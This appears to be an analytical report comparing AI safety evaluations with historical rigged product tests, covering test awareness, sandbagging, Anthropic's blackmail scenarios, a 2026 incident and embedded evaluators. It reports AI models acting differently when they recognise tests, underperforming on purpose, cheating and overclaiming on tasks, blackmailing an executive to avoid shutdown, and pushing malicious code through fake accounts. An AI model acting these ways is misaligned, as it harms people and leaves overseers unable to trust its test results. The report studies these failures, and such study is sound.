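Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

For its November system card, Anthropic had each transcript from an automated audit reviewed with tools that read the model's internal signals. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the signals connected the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, a higher share than any earlier model in the comparison.

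In separate tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, UK AISI found that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

| Model | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test | About 29% |
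| Opus 5 | Anthropic audit transcripts in which recognition shaped a choice | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |
| Mythos 5.2, pre-release | UK AISI runs in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |

Only the four figures from 32% to 43% use the same measure. The 96% does not correct the 43%, because a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. UK AISI also used different scenarios.

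Other developers have reported similar behaviour. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once told about a monitor, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, as AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reported. More broadly, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a technical report from UK AISI, found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

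### How much recognition could change a result

In a post, cheema complains that Anthropic measured how often recognising a test shaped the model's choices but barely estimated how it changed the model's behaviour. The model might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have accepted, or it might only mention that it suspects a test, and these have very different implications for safety.

Some arithmetic shows why the missing estimate matters. Suppose that a model recognises a test in a share *a* of runs. It misbehaves in a fraction *v* of those runs and a fraction *u* of the others. The test will then record

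observed rate = (1 − a) × u + a × v

If recognition suppresses misbehaviour completely, *v* is zero and *u*, the rate when the model does not recognise the test, equals the observed rate divided by (1 − a). An observed rate of 1% would then mean that *u* is 1.8% if the model recognises the test in 43% of runs, and 25% if it does so in 96% of runs.

A test that finds no misbehaviour can also be much weaker evidence than it looks. If a model behaves well in 100 independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of misbehaviour is about 3%. If the model recognised 96 of those runs as tests, only the other four are informative, and the upper limit rises to 53% (1 − 0.05^(1/4)).

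These are worst cases. Recognising a test may have no effect on a model's behaviour, or could make it worse if the model infers that no real person can be harmed. But if a developer reports only the observed rate, readers cannot tell which case applies.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, when placed in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5. The new model also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Better training, rather than test awareness, may explain most of the improvement. Opus 5.5 provides mild evidence for this, since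 it did about as well (3.3%) with a lower awareness score.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that tested the effect on behaviour directly. The researcher gave Fable 5.2 a "honeypot", a task with a tempting way to cheat, and added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
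|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The large drop for Fable 5.2 is good evidence that announcing the test changed its behaviour on this task. It does not show how often the model recognises tests without being told, and the added line may have worked partly as a hint to behave well. The researcher did the work in a couple of days and called it very tentative.

The same post gives a reason to distrust low cheating rates on such tasks. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Yet Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. The researcher tentatively concluded that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5.

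### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. A developer can sandbag by using weak elicitation, or the model can do it itself. Researchers who study sandbagging by models usually compare a model's scores when it has a reason to do badly with its scores when it doesn't.

In the 2024 paper that introduced the term to AI research, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. The models did, although they answered correctly under other instructions. Summerfield and colleagues objected that a model that simply follows instructions would do the same. The experiment shows that a developer could make a model hide an ability on request, which is worrying for a regulator that relies on the developer's tests. It is much weaker evidence that models would hide abilities unprompted.

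Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, gave models a less direct instruction, which was to pursue progress in mathematics. It let them learn that they would not be deployed if they answered more than half of a set of arithmetic questions correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they needed to underperform. The researchers supplied both the goal and the reason to underperform, although they did not tell the models to fail, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in an ordinary evaluation.

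UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but UK AISI had no evidence that any did so spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). That finding is a year old and covers earlier models. The absence of evidence is also less reassuring than usual, because successful sandbagging looks like a lack of ability.

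UK AISI tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging that same month. One team trained some models to underperform, and another tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Further training on the task restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

Developers have begun to discuss the problem in their own documents. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes a section on potential sandbagging in dangerous-capability tests. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists two relevant limitations of the company's safety case: its models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believed, and evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

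### Where the Volkswagen comparison fails

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise a test and connected it to the emissions controls. An AI model could learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Models learn from huge amounts of text, some of which discusses AI evaluations, and developers then train them further on artificial tasks that may resemble tests. A model's ability to recognise a test is therefore not evidence that its developer cheated.

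The evidence about behaviour also differs. Once Volkswagen admitted what its software did, there was no doubt that recognising a test changed the cars' emissions, because the software was designed to do that. An AI model has no comparable line of code to read. High awareness figures such as 43% or 96% don't establish that a model would behave worse in real use. Only comparing its behaviour under different conditions can establish that.

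Comparing behaviour under test with behaviour in ordinary use was easier for cars, because researchers could measure the same gases in the same units on the road and in the laboratory, then compare both with a legal limit. Misbehaviour by an AI model is harder to define, and the serious kinds may be too rare to appear in a short period of ordinary use.

In both cases, a regulator who relies on a test can still reach the wrong conclusion. The developer's responsibility depends on what it knows and discloses. Anthropic published its figures on test awareness and said they limited its confidence, so its tests are closer to a disclosed simplification than to Volkswagen's deception. A developer would be reporting selectively if it found that its model behaved worse when the model did not recognise a test, and published only the better results.

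### Anthropic's blackmail scenarios

Most of the tests discussed so far could have made a product look better than it was. Critics of some AI demonstrations say instead that researchers arranged them to make models look more dangerous than they are.

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Researchers gave a model control of the email system at an invented company and told it to promote American industrial competitiveness. Emails the model could read showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon and replace it with a system that had a different goal. The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmailing Johnson was a way to prevent the shutdown, but they did not tell the model to do it.

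Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers and ran the scenario 100 times for each. No real person was involved. The rates below cover some of the models.

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
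| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario, so Anthropic adapted it for them. In that version, o3 blackmailed the executive in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Llama 4 Maverick did so in 12% of runs of an adapted version.

The 100 runs make each rate fairly precise for this scenario, but they provide very little information about other situations because they all share nearly the same emails, goal and threat. A rate of 96% does not mean that Claude Opus 4 would blackmail 96% of executives who planned to replace it.

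Anthropic also ran the scenario without the threat of replacement or the conflict between goals, and almost none of the models misbehaved. In another version, it asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. This fits the idea that recognising a test suppresses bad behaviour, but does not prove it. The model formed its own view in each run, and whatever led it to call a run real might also have made blackmail more likely.

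### The criticism that the tests were contrived

Summerfield and colleagues argued in July 2025 that many such studies used elaborate fiction that encouraged the behaviour they then reported. They noted that the blackmail study's supplementary material acknowledged that the scenario closed off other ways to reach the goal and put strong pressure on the model. A harmful act in such a scenario shows that a model is capable of it, but is much weaker evidence of the model's propensity to act that way in an ordinary setting.

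Summerfield and colleagues draw a comparison with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers were excited when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Later the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues worry that AI researchers may also choose striking examples and give hints without noticing.

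One of their examples is the story that OpenAI's GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. A researcher had suggested the website and had to browse it for the model, which could not. The prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much help the model received with the lie. The problem is undisclosed help, as with the enhanced target in the Cold War interceptor test.

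The critics also pointed out that a menacing story can make an ordinary result look alarming. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert but also told it that another was better, and it sometimes recommended each, nobody would call this dangerous. When the conflicting instructions are to finish a task and to shut down, the same inconsistency looks like an attempt to avoid shutdown. Researchers could test this explanation by running both versions.

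They also objected to the language of the studies, arguing that a model can play many roles, and that playing a gangster convincingly doesn't make an actor likely to commit crimes. This argument has less force when a model has real tools, because a person who receives a threatening email is threatened even if the model sent it while playing a role.

The complaints about anecdotes and missing controls apply less to the blackmail study, because Anthropic reported rates for many models and ran versions without the threat. The objection that the situation was unusually narrow still stands, and Anthropic largely accepted it. The company said it had deliberately limited the models' options, that real situations usually offer more, and that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments.

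### What a stress test can establish

The main defence of these scenarios is that a stress test need only show that a behaviour is possible. Engineers load a bridge model until it breaks to learn how it fails, even if no real bridge will carry that load. In an earlier experiment, a model traded shares on inside information and then lied about it. The researchers said that they were not estimating how likely such behaviour was and treated the result "as an existence proof".

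This defence is logically sound, because even one artificial example disproves the claim that a model would never blackmail anyone. Developers can then look for the cause and change the models' training before the models have wider access to email or company records. A scenario with no pressure might need millions of runs to reveal the same weakness.

But an existence proof, like a single missile intercept against one bright balloon, cannot show how often the same result would occur. The blackmail study is best described as a disclosed simplification, because Anthropic explained how it had built the scenario. Readers who saw only "96%" in a headline could easily have mistaken it for a forecast.

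Researchers learn more from a demonstration of dangerous behavior when they vary the scenario. They can add a harmless way out, weaken the pressure on the model and change the story, then report how the rate of the behavior changes. Blackmail that persists across many ordinary-looking situations supports a much stronger claim about the model than blackmail that occurs only in a narrow trap and disappears as soon as the model has another option.

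### The July 2026 incident

A year after *Lessons from a Chimp*, a UK AISI test accidentally produced evidence from outside a fictional setting. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, a standard cybersecurity exercise. The model had internet access, as was usual for the institute's tests at the time, and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

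UK AISI then recreated the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

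The incident weakens the argument that bad behaviour in a test doesn't count if the model thought the situation was fake, because Mythos 5 concluded that real people were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. However, the incident doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the institute had given the model a hacking task and removed its usual safeguards.

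Newer models behaved better in the follow-up tests. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. Repeating the same tests cannot settle this if the newer models recognise them. Researchers would need tests that the models do not recognise, or evidence of how the models behave in real use.

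## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the main cases. Time to exposure runs from the test or claim until the public, or the people relying on it, learned about the problem. The Cruise row concerns reports about a crash rather than a test.

| Case | Who ran the test | Who was to be persuaded | How it misled | Who exposed it | Time to exposure | Penalty | Grade of evidence |
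|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing Overlay, 1983–84 | US Army | Soviet Union; Congress also relied on it | Plan to fake a hit, later dropped; target easier to see | Former officials, then GAO | About 10 years | None known | Proven attempt to deceive; undisclosed help |
| IFT-1A sensor flight, 1997 | Boeing and TRW (analysis) | Pentagon | Claimed success from a third of the signals | Former TRW engineer; the contractors' own addendum | 9 months | None; court dismissed the suit | Disputed allegation |
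| Intercept tests with one balloon, from 1999 | Pentagon | Congress | Decoy looked unlike the warhead | Pentagon itself | Disclosed | None | Disclosed simplification |
| Sergeant York, 1984 | Army, with Ford's help | Congress and Defense Secretary | Summary left out key limits; reflectors on a target | GAO and the press | Months | None for the reporting | Clear omissions, but intent unproven; reflectors disputed |
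| Bradley, 1985 | Army | Congress | Shots avoided the ammunition | Pentagon test manager, then GAO | About a year | None known | Clear bias; rigging disputed |
| Arconic panels, 2004–07 | French laboratory | Certifier and customers | Withheld the bad result | Public inquiry | Over 9 years | No criminal penalty so far | Proven deception |
| Kingspan foam, 2008 | Testing company | Certifier and customers | Used an old product's pass | Public inquiry | 12 years | No criminal penalty so far | Proven deception |
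| Celotex foam, 2014 | Testing company | Builders and inspectors | Hid fire-resistant boards | Public inquiry's expert | 4 years | No criminal penalty so far | Proven deception |
| Volkswagen, to 2015 | Regulators, among others | Regulators and customers | Cleaned the exhaust fully only in tests | University researchers, then California's regulator | Over a year after the first road tests | $2.8 billion | Proven deception |
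| Boeing simulator session, 2019 | FAA and Boeing | FAA | Boeing coached the pilots | FAA inspector, through the Senate | 17 months | None known | Rigged, according to a Senate committee |
| Cruise, 2023 | No test | Regulators | Left out the dragging | Another agency told California's DMV | Within 3 weeks | $2.1 million in fines; lost permits | Written report proven; briefings disputed |
| Llama 4, 2025 | LMArena | Developers and buyers | Entered a version Meta did not release | Researchers who read the fine print | Days | None | Special version established; intent disputed |
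| Blackmail scenarios, 2025 | Anthropic | Researchers and the public | Left the model few alternatives | Anthropic itself | Disclosed | None | Disclosed simplification |

### Accurate results with missing conditions

Most of the misleading results were accurate, but the seller left out a condition on which the result depended. Celotex's wall passed, Volkswagen's cars ran clean in the laboratory, and voters liked the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered. Such claims are hard to challenge because anyone who checks the stated figure will find that it is correct. Arconic is an exception, since it told customers that both forms of its panel were class B when only the riveted form had earned that grade. The Army's plan for the Homing Overlay tests would also have produced a false result.

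Some tests misled because the sponsor and the audience had different questions. Stars and Stripes (1986) reported that Joseph Navarro, whose Pentagon office oversaw live-fire testing, defended the Bradley tests as a systematic search for weak points that the Army could then protect. A critic from a group that monitored military purchasing wanted to know how often a Bradley would blow up when hit in combat. The Army's shots suited Navarro's purpose but not the critic's. Similarly, the 1997 sensor flight was an experiment to reduce risk, but officials later cited it as evidence that the system could recognise a warhead.

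Volkswagen and Celotex agreed with their regulators or customers that the tests were meant to establish whether a car met an emissions limit or a wall met a fire standard. Without an agreed pass mark, a sponsor can reply that critics have misunderstood the purpose of the test, but Volkswagen and Celotex did not have that excuse. This may partly explain why the inquiries into cars and cladding reached firmer conclusions than those into weapons.

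An account can also be incomplete without anyone planning it. Connor (1984), the GAO official who testified about the Sergeant York, told the Senate that several Army groups tested weapons and reported their results piecemeal, with nobody responsible for assessing the results together. GAO later reviewed the gun and blamed "unwarranted optimism", which it attributed partly to the Army letting only a few officials monitor the early development.

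### Control of the data and of the product

In most of the weapons cases the sponsor controlled the data, which also affected later inquiries. GAO asked the missile defence office for documents on TRW's software in September 2000 and received them almost four months later. GAO said the office's release process had significantly slowed its work.

Outside bodies tested Celotex's wall and Llama 4, and California's regulator tested Volkswagens in its own laboratory. All three tests gave misleading results because the seller had supplied or designed what was being tested. The Cruise case differs because the company gave the federal regulator the complete video within hours, then left the dragging of the pedestrian out of its written report.

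Reviewers who reuse a sponsor's data can make a claim look better supported than it is. Nichols Research, the first reviewer of TRW's software, had planned to use real signals from the flight but lacked the resources. The second team had two months and was told to use the available data, which came from the contractors. The Justice Department relied mainly on these two reviews, but also considered advice from an Army legal agency, whose officials later told GAO they remembered very little about the case. Justice therefore had several opinions but no independent check of the raw data.

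GAO's own report had a related limitation. In April 2002, GAO received a letter complaining that its report had not highlighted that nobody had verified the contractor's claims. Walker, who headed GAO, replied that it had focused on whether the contractors disclosed the test's results and limitations. This was a legitimate question, but readers can easily mistake a finding of adequate disclosure for a finding that the claim was true. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*, the Pentagon and the contractors called the report irrelevant because the Pentagon had since chosen a different design. That choice made the test less important to the missile programme, but it did not affect whether the contractors had described the test fairly.

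Reusing a sponsor's data can be useful. The Pentagon's test office used the Army's data on the Sergeant York and reached a much harsher conclusion than the Army had, and GAO confirmed the Homing Overlay deception plan from official records. A second analyst can catch a generous interpretation of the data, but is unlikely to catch a biased selection without seeing what the sponsor left out.

The penalties do not closely follow the strength of the evidence. Volkswagen and Cruise were penalised mainly for deceiving regulators or withholding information from them, which prosecutors and agencies could prove from records. The Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York because the gun performed poorly, and nobody is known to have been penalised for how the Army reported its tests. The Grenfell inquiry established that three cladding companies had practised deception, yet prosecutors are still considering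 charges nine years after the fire. Hits Radio reported that the possible offences include fraud, manslaughter and misconduct in public office.

### How deception comes to light

The best-known study of who exposes corporate wrongdoing uses a much larger set of cases than this one. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed smaller and foreign companies, dismissed cases, small settlements and other weak or unsuitable cases, which left 216. They then read about 800 news reports per case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud. In 152 cases, someone other than the company's management or board did.

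Employees exposed 17% of these cases. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed about 15%, while journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each. Auditors exposed about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, exposed 7%. Giving more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements raises the journalists' share to 24%.

Access to information and personal reward help explain these figures. People with inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, although this difference disappeared when larger cases were given more weight. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where they can often sue on the government's behalf and share the money recovered, and 14% in other industries. Successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. But 82% of the employees whose names became public said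 their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

Auditors also had reason to keep quiet. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client around that time, compared with about 15% when someone else exposed the fraud. The companies that tested and certified the Grenfell cladding also depended on fees from the firms they were judging.

The study's exact proportions probably do not apply to product tests. Fraud at a listed company affects its share price, so investors can profit from finding it, but they have no similar way to profit from finding a rigged classified missile test. The study's cases are also allegations that companies settled, usually without admitting wrongdoing. And the study might credit a journalist with exposing a fraud when an employee had secretly tipped them off.

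The finding about access fits the test cases better. People inside the programme or the responsible agency raised the alarm about the Homing Overlay tests, TRW's software, the Bradley and the Boeing session, though in the Bradley and Boeing cases they worked for the government, not the seller. At Celotex, an employee discovered the hidden boards within months and told nobody.

The former TRW engineer sued under the same law that rewards health-care whistleblowers. Her case is consistent with the idea that financial rewards encourage people to come forward, but the possible reward also made her a less independent adviser to the investigators.

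Insiders can be partly wrong too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, four unnamed former officials told the New York Times that the Pentagon had rigged the 1984 Homing Overlay test. They also said the wider deception had helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars. GAO confirmed that a deception plan had existed but found that the 1984 hit was real.

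Exposure was fastest when outsiders could examine the product or a full recording, as with Llama 4 and Cruise. It was slowest when the evidence was in company files or classified records, as with Arconic, Kingspan and the Homing Overlay tests. The 1997 sensor flight is an exception, probably because a lawsuit and a fraud investigation were already under way. Thirteen cases are too few to establish a general rule.

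### How common is rigging?

These cases are known because somebody exposed or disclosed them, so they cannot show how common rigging is. An estimate would also need the chance that a rigged test comes to light:

share of tests that are rigged = share exposed as rigged ÷ chance that a rigged test is exposed

Suppose that inquiries expose 1% of all tests as rigged. If half of all rigged tests come to light, the true share is 2%, but if only one in 20 does, it is 20%. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely a rigged product test is to come to light. Without the Grenfell fire, the cladding companies' conduct might never have become public. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that their sample similarly omits frauds that nobody caught and those that companies stopped before the public heard of them.

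The selection of cases also limits what the patterns can predict, because sponsors control the data in many honest tests too. Siderise, the maker of Grenfell Tower's fire barriers, shows that a company can pay for its own tests without setting out to mislead. A sponsor's control of a test creates an opportunity to rig it, but is weak evidence that the sponsor did so.

Checking a group of tests, whether or not anyone had complained about them, would provide better evidence. The closest example here is GAO's check of the Pentagon's summaries for eight weapons, which found important omissions or inaccuracies in all eight. The sample is small and poor reporting is not the same as rigging, but the result suggests that incomplete reports to Congress were common in the early 1980s.

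### Could scrutiny discourage useful tests?

Developers might test less if every early failure brought bad publicity or a threat to their funding. GAO's *Best Practices* (2000), which compares weapon programmes with successful companies, supports this concern. The Army bought 6,700 cargo trailers before tests showed that they damaged the trucks towing them. The Navy's SLAM-ER missile went through more than 6,000 tests, but unrealistic conditions hid some of its limitations, and it failed when the customer tested it realistically. AT&T, by contrast, tried to provoke major failures early ("break it big early").

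GAO proposed that the Pentagon avoid holding major tests in the same budget year as major funding decisions, but dropped the idea after the Pentagon objected that it would delay weapons and raise costs. Twenty-five years later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) still described weapon programmes as structured to "fail slow". The Army, for example, had received nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that did not meet soldiers' needs and were going into storage. Leading companies, by contrast, reviewed the case for each product at least every six months and could stop a weak one before making a major investment.

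This is a strong argument against cancelling a programme over one early failure, but a weaker one against requiring an honest account of the test. Celotex was free to rebuild its wall after the first one failed, and the inquiry condemned it for hiding how it had built the second. Still, a duty to disclose every failure to a regulator would have a drawback, because companies might run fewer exploratory tests. That effect is hard to measure, since a test that a company decides not to run leaves no result.

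### How AI tests differ from hardware tests

AI evaluators can repeat many tests cheaply. The Army fired ten shots at a fully loaded Bradley in the first phase, while Anthropic ran its blackmail scenario 100 times for each of 16 models. If ten independent trials produce no bad outcome, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 26%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 trials. But cheap tests also make selective reporting easier. Celotex tested two walls in 2014, while Meta, according to researchers, privately tested 27 chatbot variants in the first three months of 2025.

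Models also change quickly. Kingspan changed its foam once and kept using the old result for years, but Anthropic's Mythos went from a preview to version 5.2 within 2026. A result for one version may not hold for the next. For example, in the small honeypot experiment on Anthropic's Fable models, announcing the test sharply reduced cheating in version 5.2 but not in version 5.1.

AI developers often have more control over access to their products than hardware makers do. An army can keep testing a gun after delivery, and researchers could put their own instruments on a Volkswagen. Many leading AI models run only on computers that the developer controls, so outsiders can send them questions but need the developer's cooperation to remove their safeguards or examine their internal signals. Llama 4 was an exception because anyone could download it.

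Finally, the model may recognise the test. A missile or a wall cannot, but the people operating a product can, as the coached pilots in the Boeing session did. California's regulator revealed Volkswagen's deception partly by changing the standard driving cycle. AI evaluators can also vary their tests, but a model may recognise the new version from its wording or from how artificial the situation seems. Extra runs do not solve this if the model recognises them as tests too.

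## Who evaluates frontier AI, and on what terms

AI developers do most of the testing of frontier models, the most capable ones, and outsiders test them largely on terms the developers have agreed to. Since October 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR has had staff working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreed to pilots with four organisations. These embedded assessors can see internal records that a system card leaves out, but the developer grants their access and can remove some kinds of information from what they publish.

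### What developers test themselves

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI systems, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI wrote it to meet its obligations under California law and the EU's code of practice. The company's system cards give the results for particular models.

Outside testers contribute to some of these cards. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of abilities such as hacking, planning laboratory work and deceiving overseers. Apollo Research reports in *Scheming research* that it tested a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for deception and sabotage and compared it with versions saved before release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reported outsiders' findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decides what is relevant,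 so a system card could be selective even if every finding in it is accurate.

Testing only the finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that developers use new models internally, often long before release, and that a model could do serious harm in that time. Much also depends on the company's own monitoring, which nobody can assess by querying a model. Apollo cites an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and argues that the problem arose much too early in development for a test of the final version to catch it. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument about internal use doesn't depend on who makes it.

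In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for a joint assessment of the risk from agents the companies used themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

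### Anthropic's terms

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Its six members received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), by the Japanese news editor 春夏冬, gives the fullest account of the terms. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers.

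| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only what a narrow investigation needs, as chosen by Anthropic | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Findings without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| 3 (METR) | Employee-like access, including to training and safeguards | Much the same as in tier 2 |

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of its models (their internal design) even from METR's team. It argues that evaluators also work with its competitors, that leaking the architecture would be damaging, and that the architecture seldom matters for assessing risk. Managers can approve exceptions. The contract also separates the team from other METR staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

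Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as confidential intellectual property, and it has the final say on whether a passage falls into one of them. METR may tell readers what access it had and whether it thinks a redaction was justified. If Anthropic applied the categories too broadly, readers would probably learn of it from METR, but they would not know what Anthropic had removed.

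Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. In an earlier pilot, Anthropic gave SecureBio an unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with the company's assessment, but Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review.

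### Who pays

Anthropic's announcement defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no shares in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded mainly by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. According to its list of updates, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

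Accenture, a consulting firm, will also place evaluators inside Anthropic, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the firm directly, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Neither kind of fund exists yet. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation and related work over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, so it may not be financially dependent on Anthropic. It still has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic satisfied, just as the testing houses that tested the Grenfell Tower cladding had a reason to satisfy the manufacturers who paid them.

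### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR has used its access to criticise Anthropic. On 20 October it published a review of a section of the August risk report in which Anthropic concluded that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or training. It doubted that Anthropic's method would have reliably detected a high risk. METR did the review under older terms that let Anthropic veto it, 春夏冬 reported, but the company removed nothing.

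This review is also good evidence that access matters. The private version of the risk report described earlier cases of worrying behaviour and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading these accounts, METR judged some risks to be higher and the monitoring to be weaker than the public version suggested. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

On 5 November, METR published two further reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because a company whose AI systems build their successors might lose control of the process. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that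 the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

According to the other November report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, rather than only the narrow categories it described in October. METR was free to state its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

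### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of employee-like access in September. On 16 November the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The next table draws on the assessors' announcements and the passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
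|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its researchers analyse models with Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards successful actions) | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
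| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game the grading | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected internal tests |

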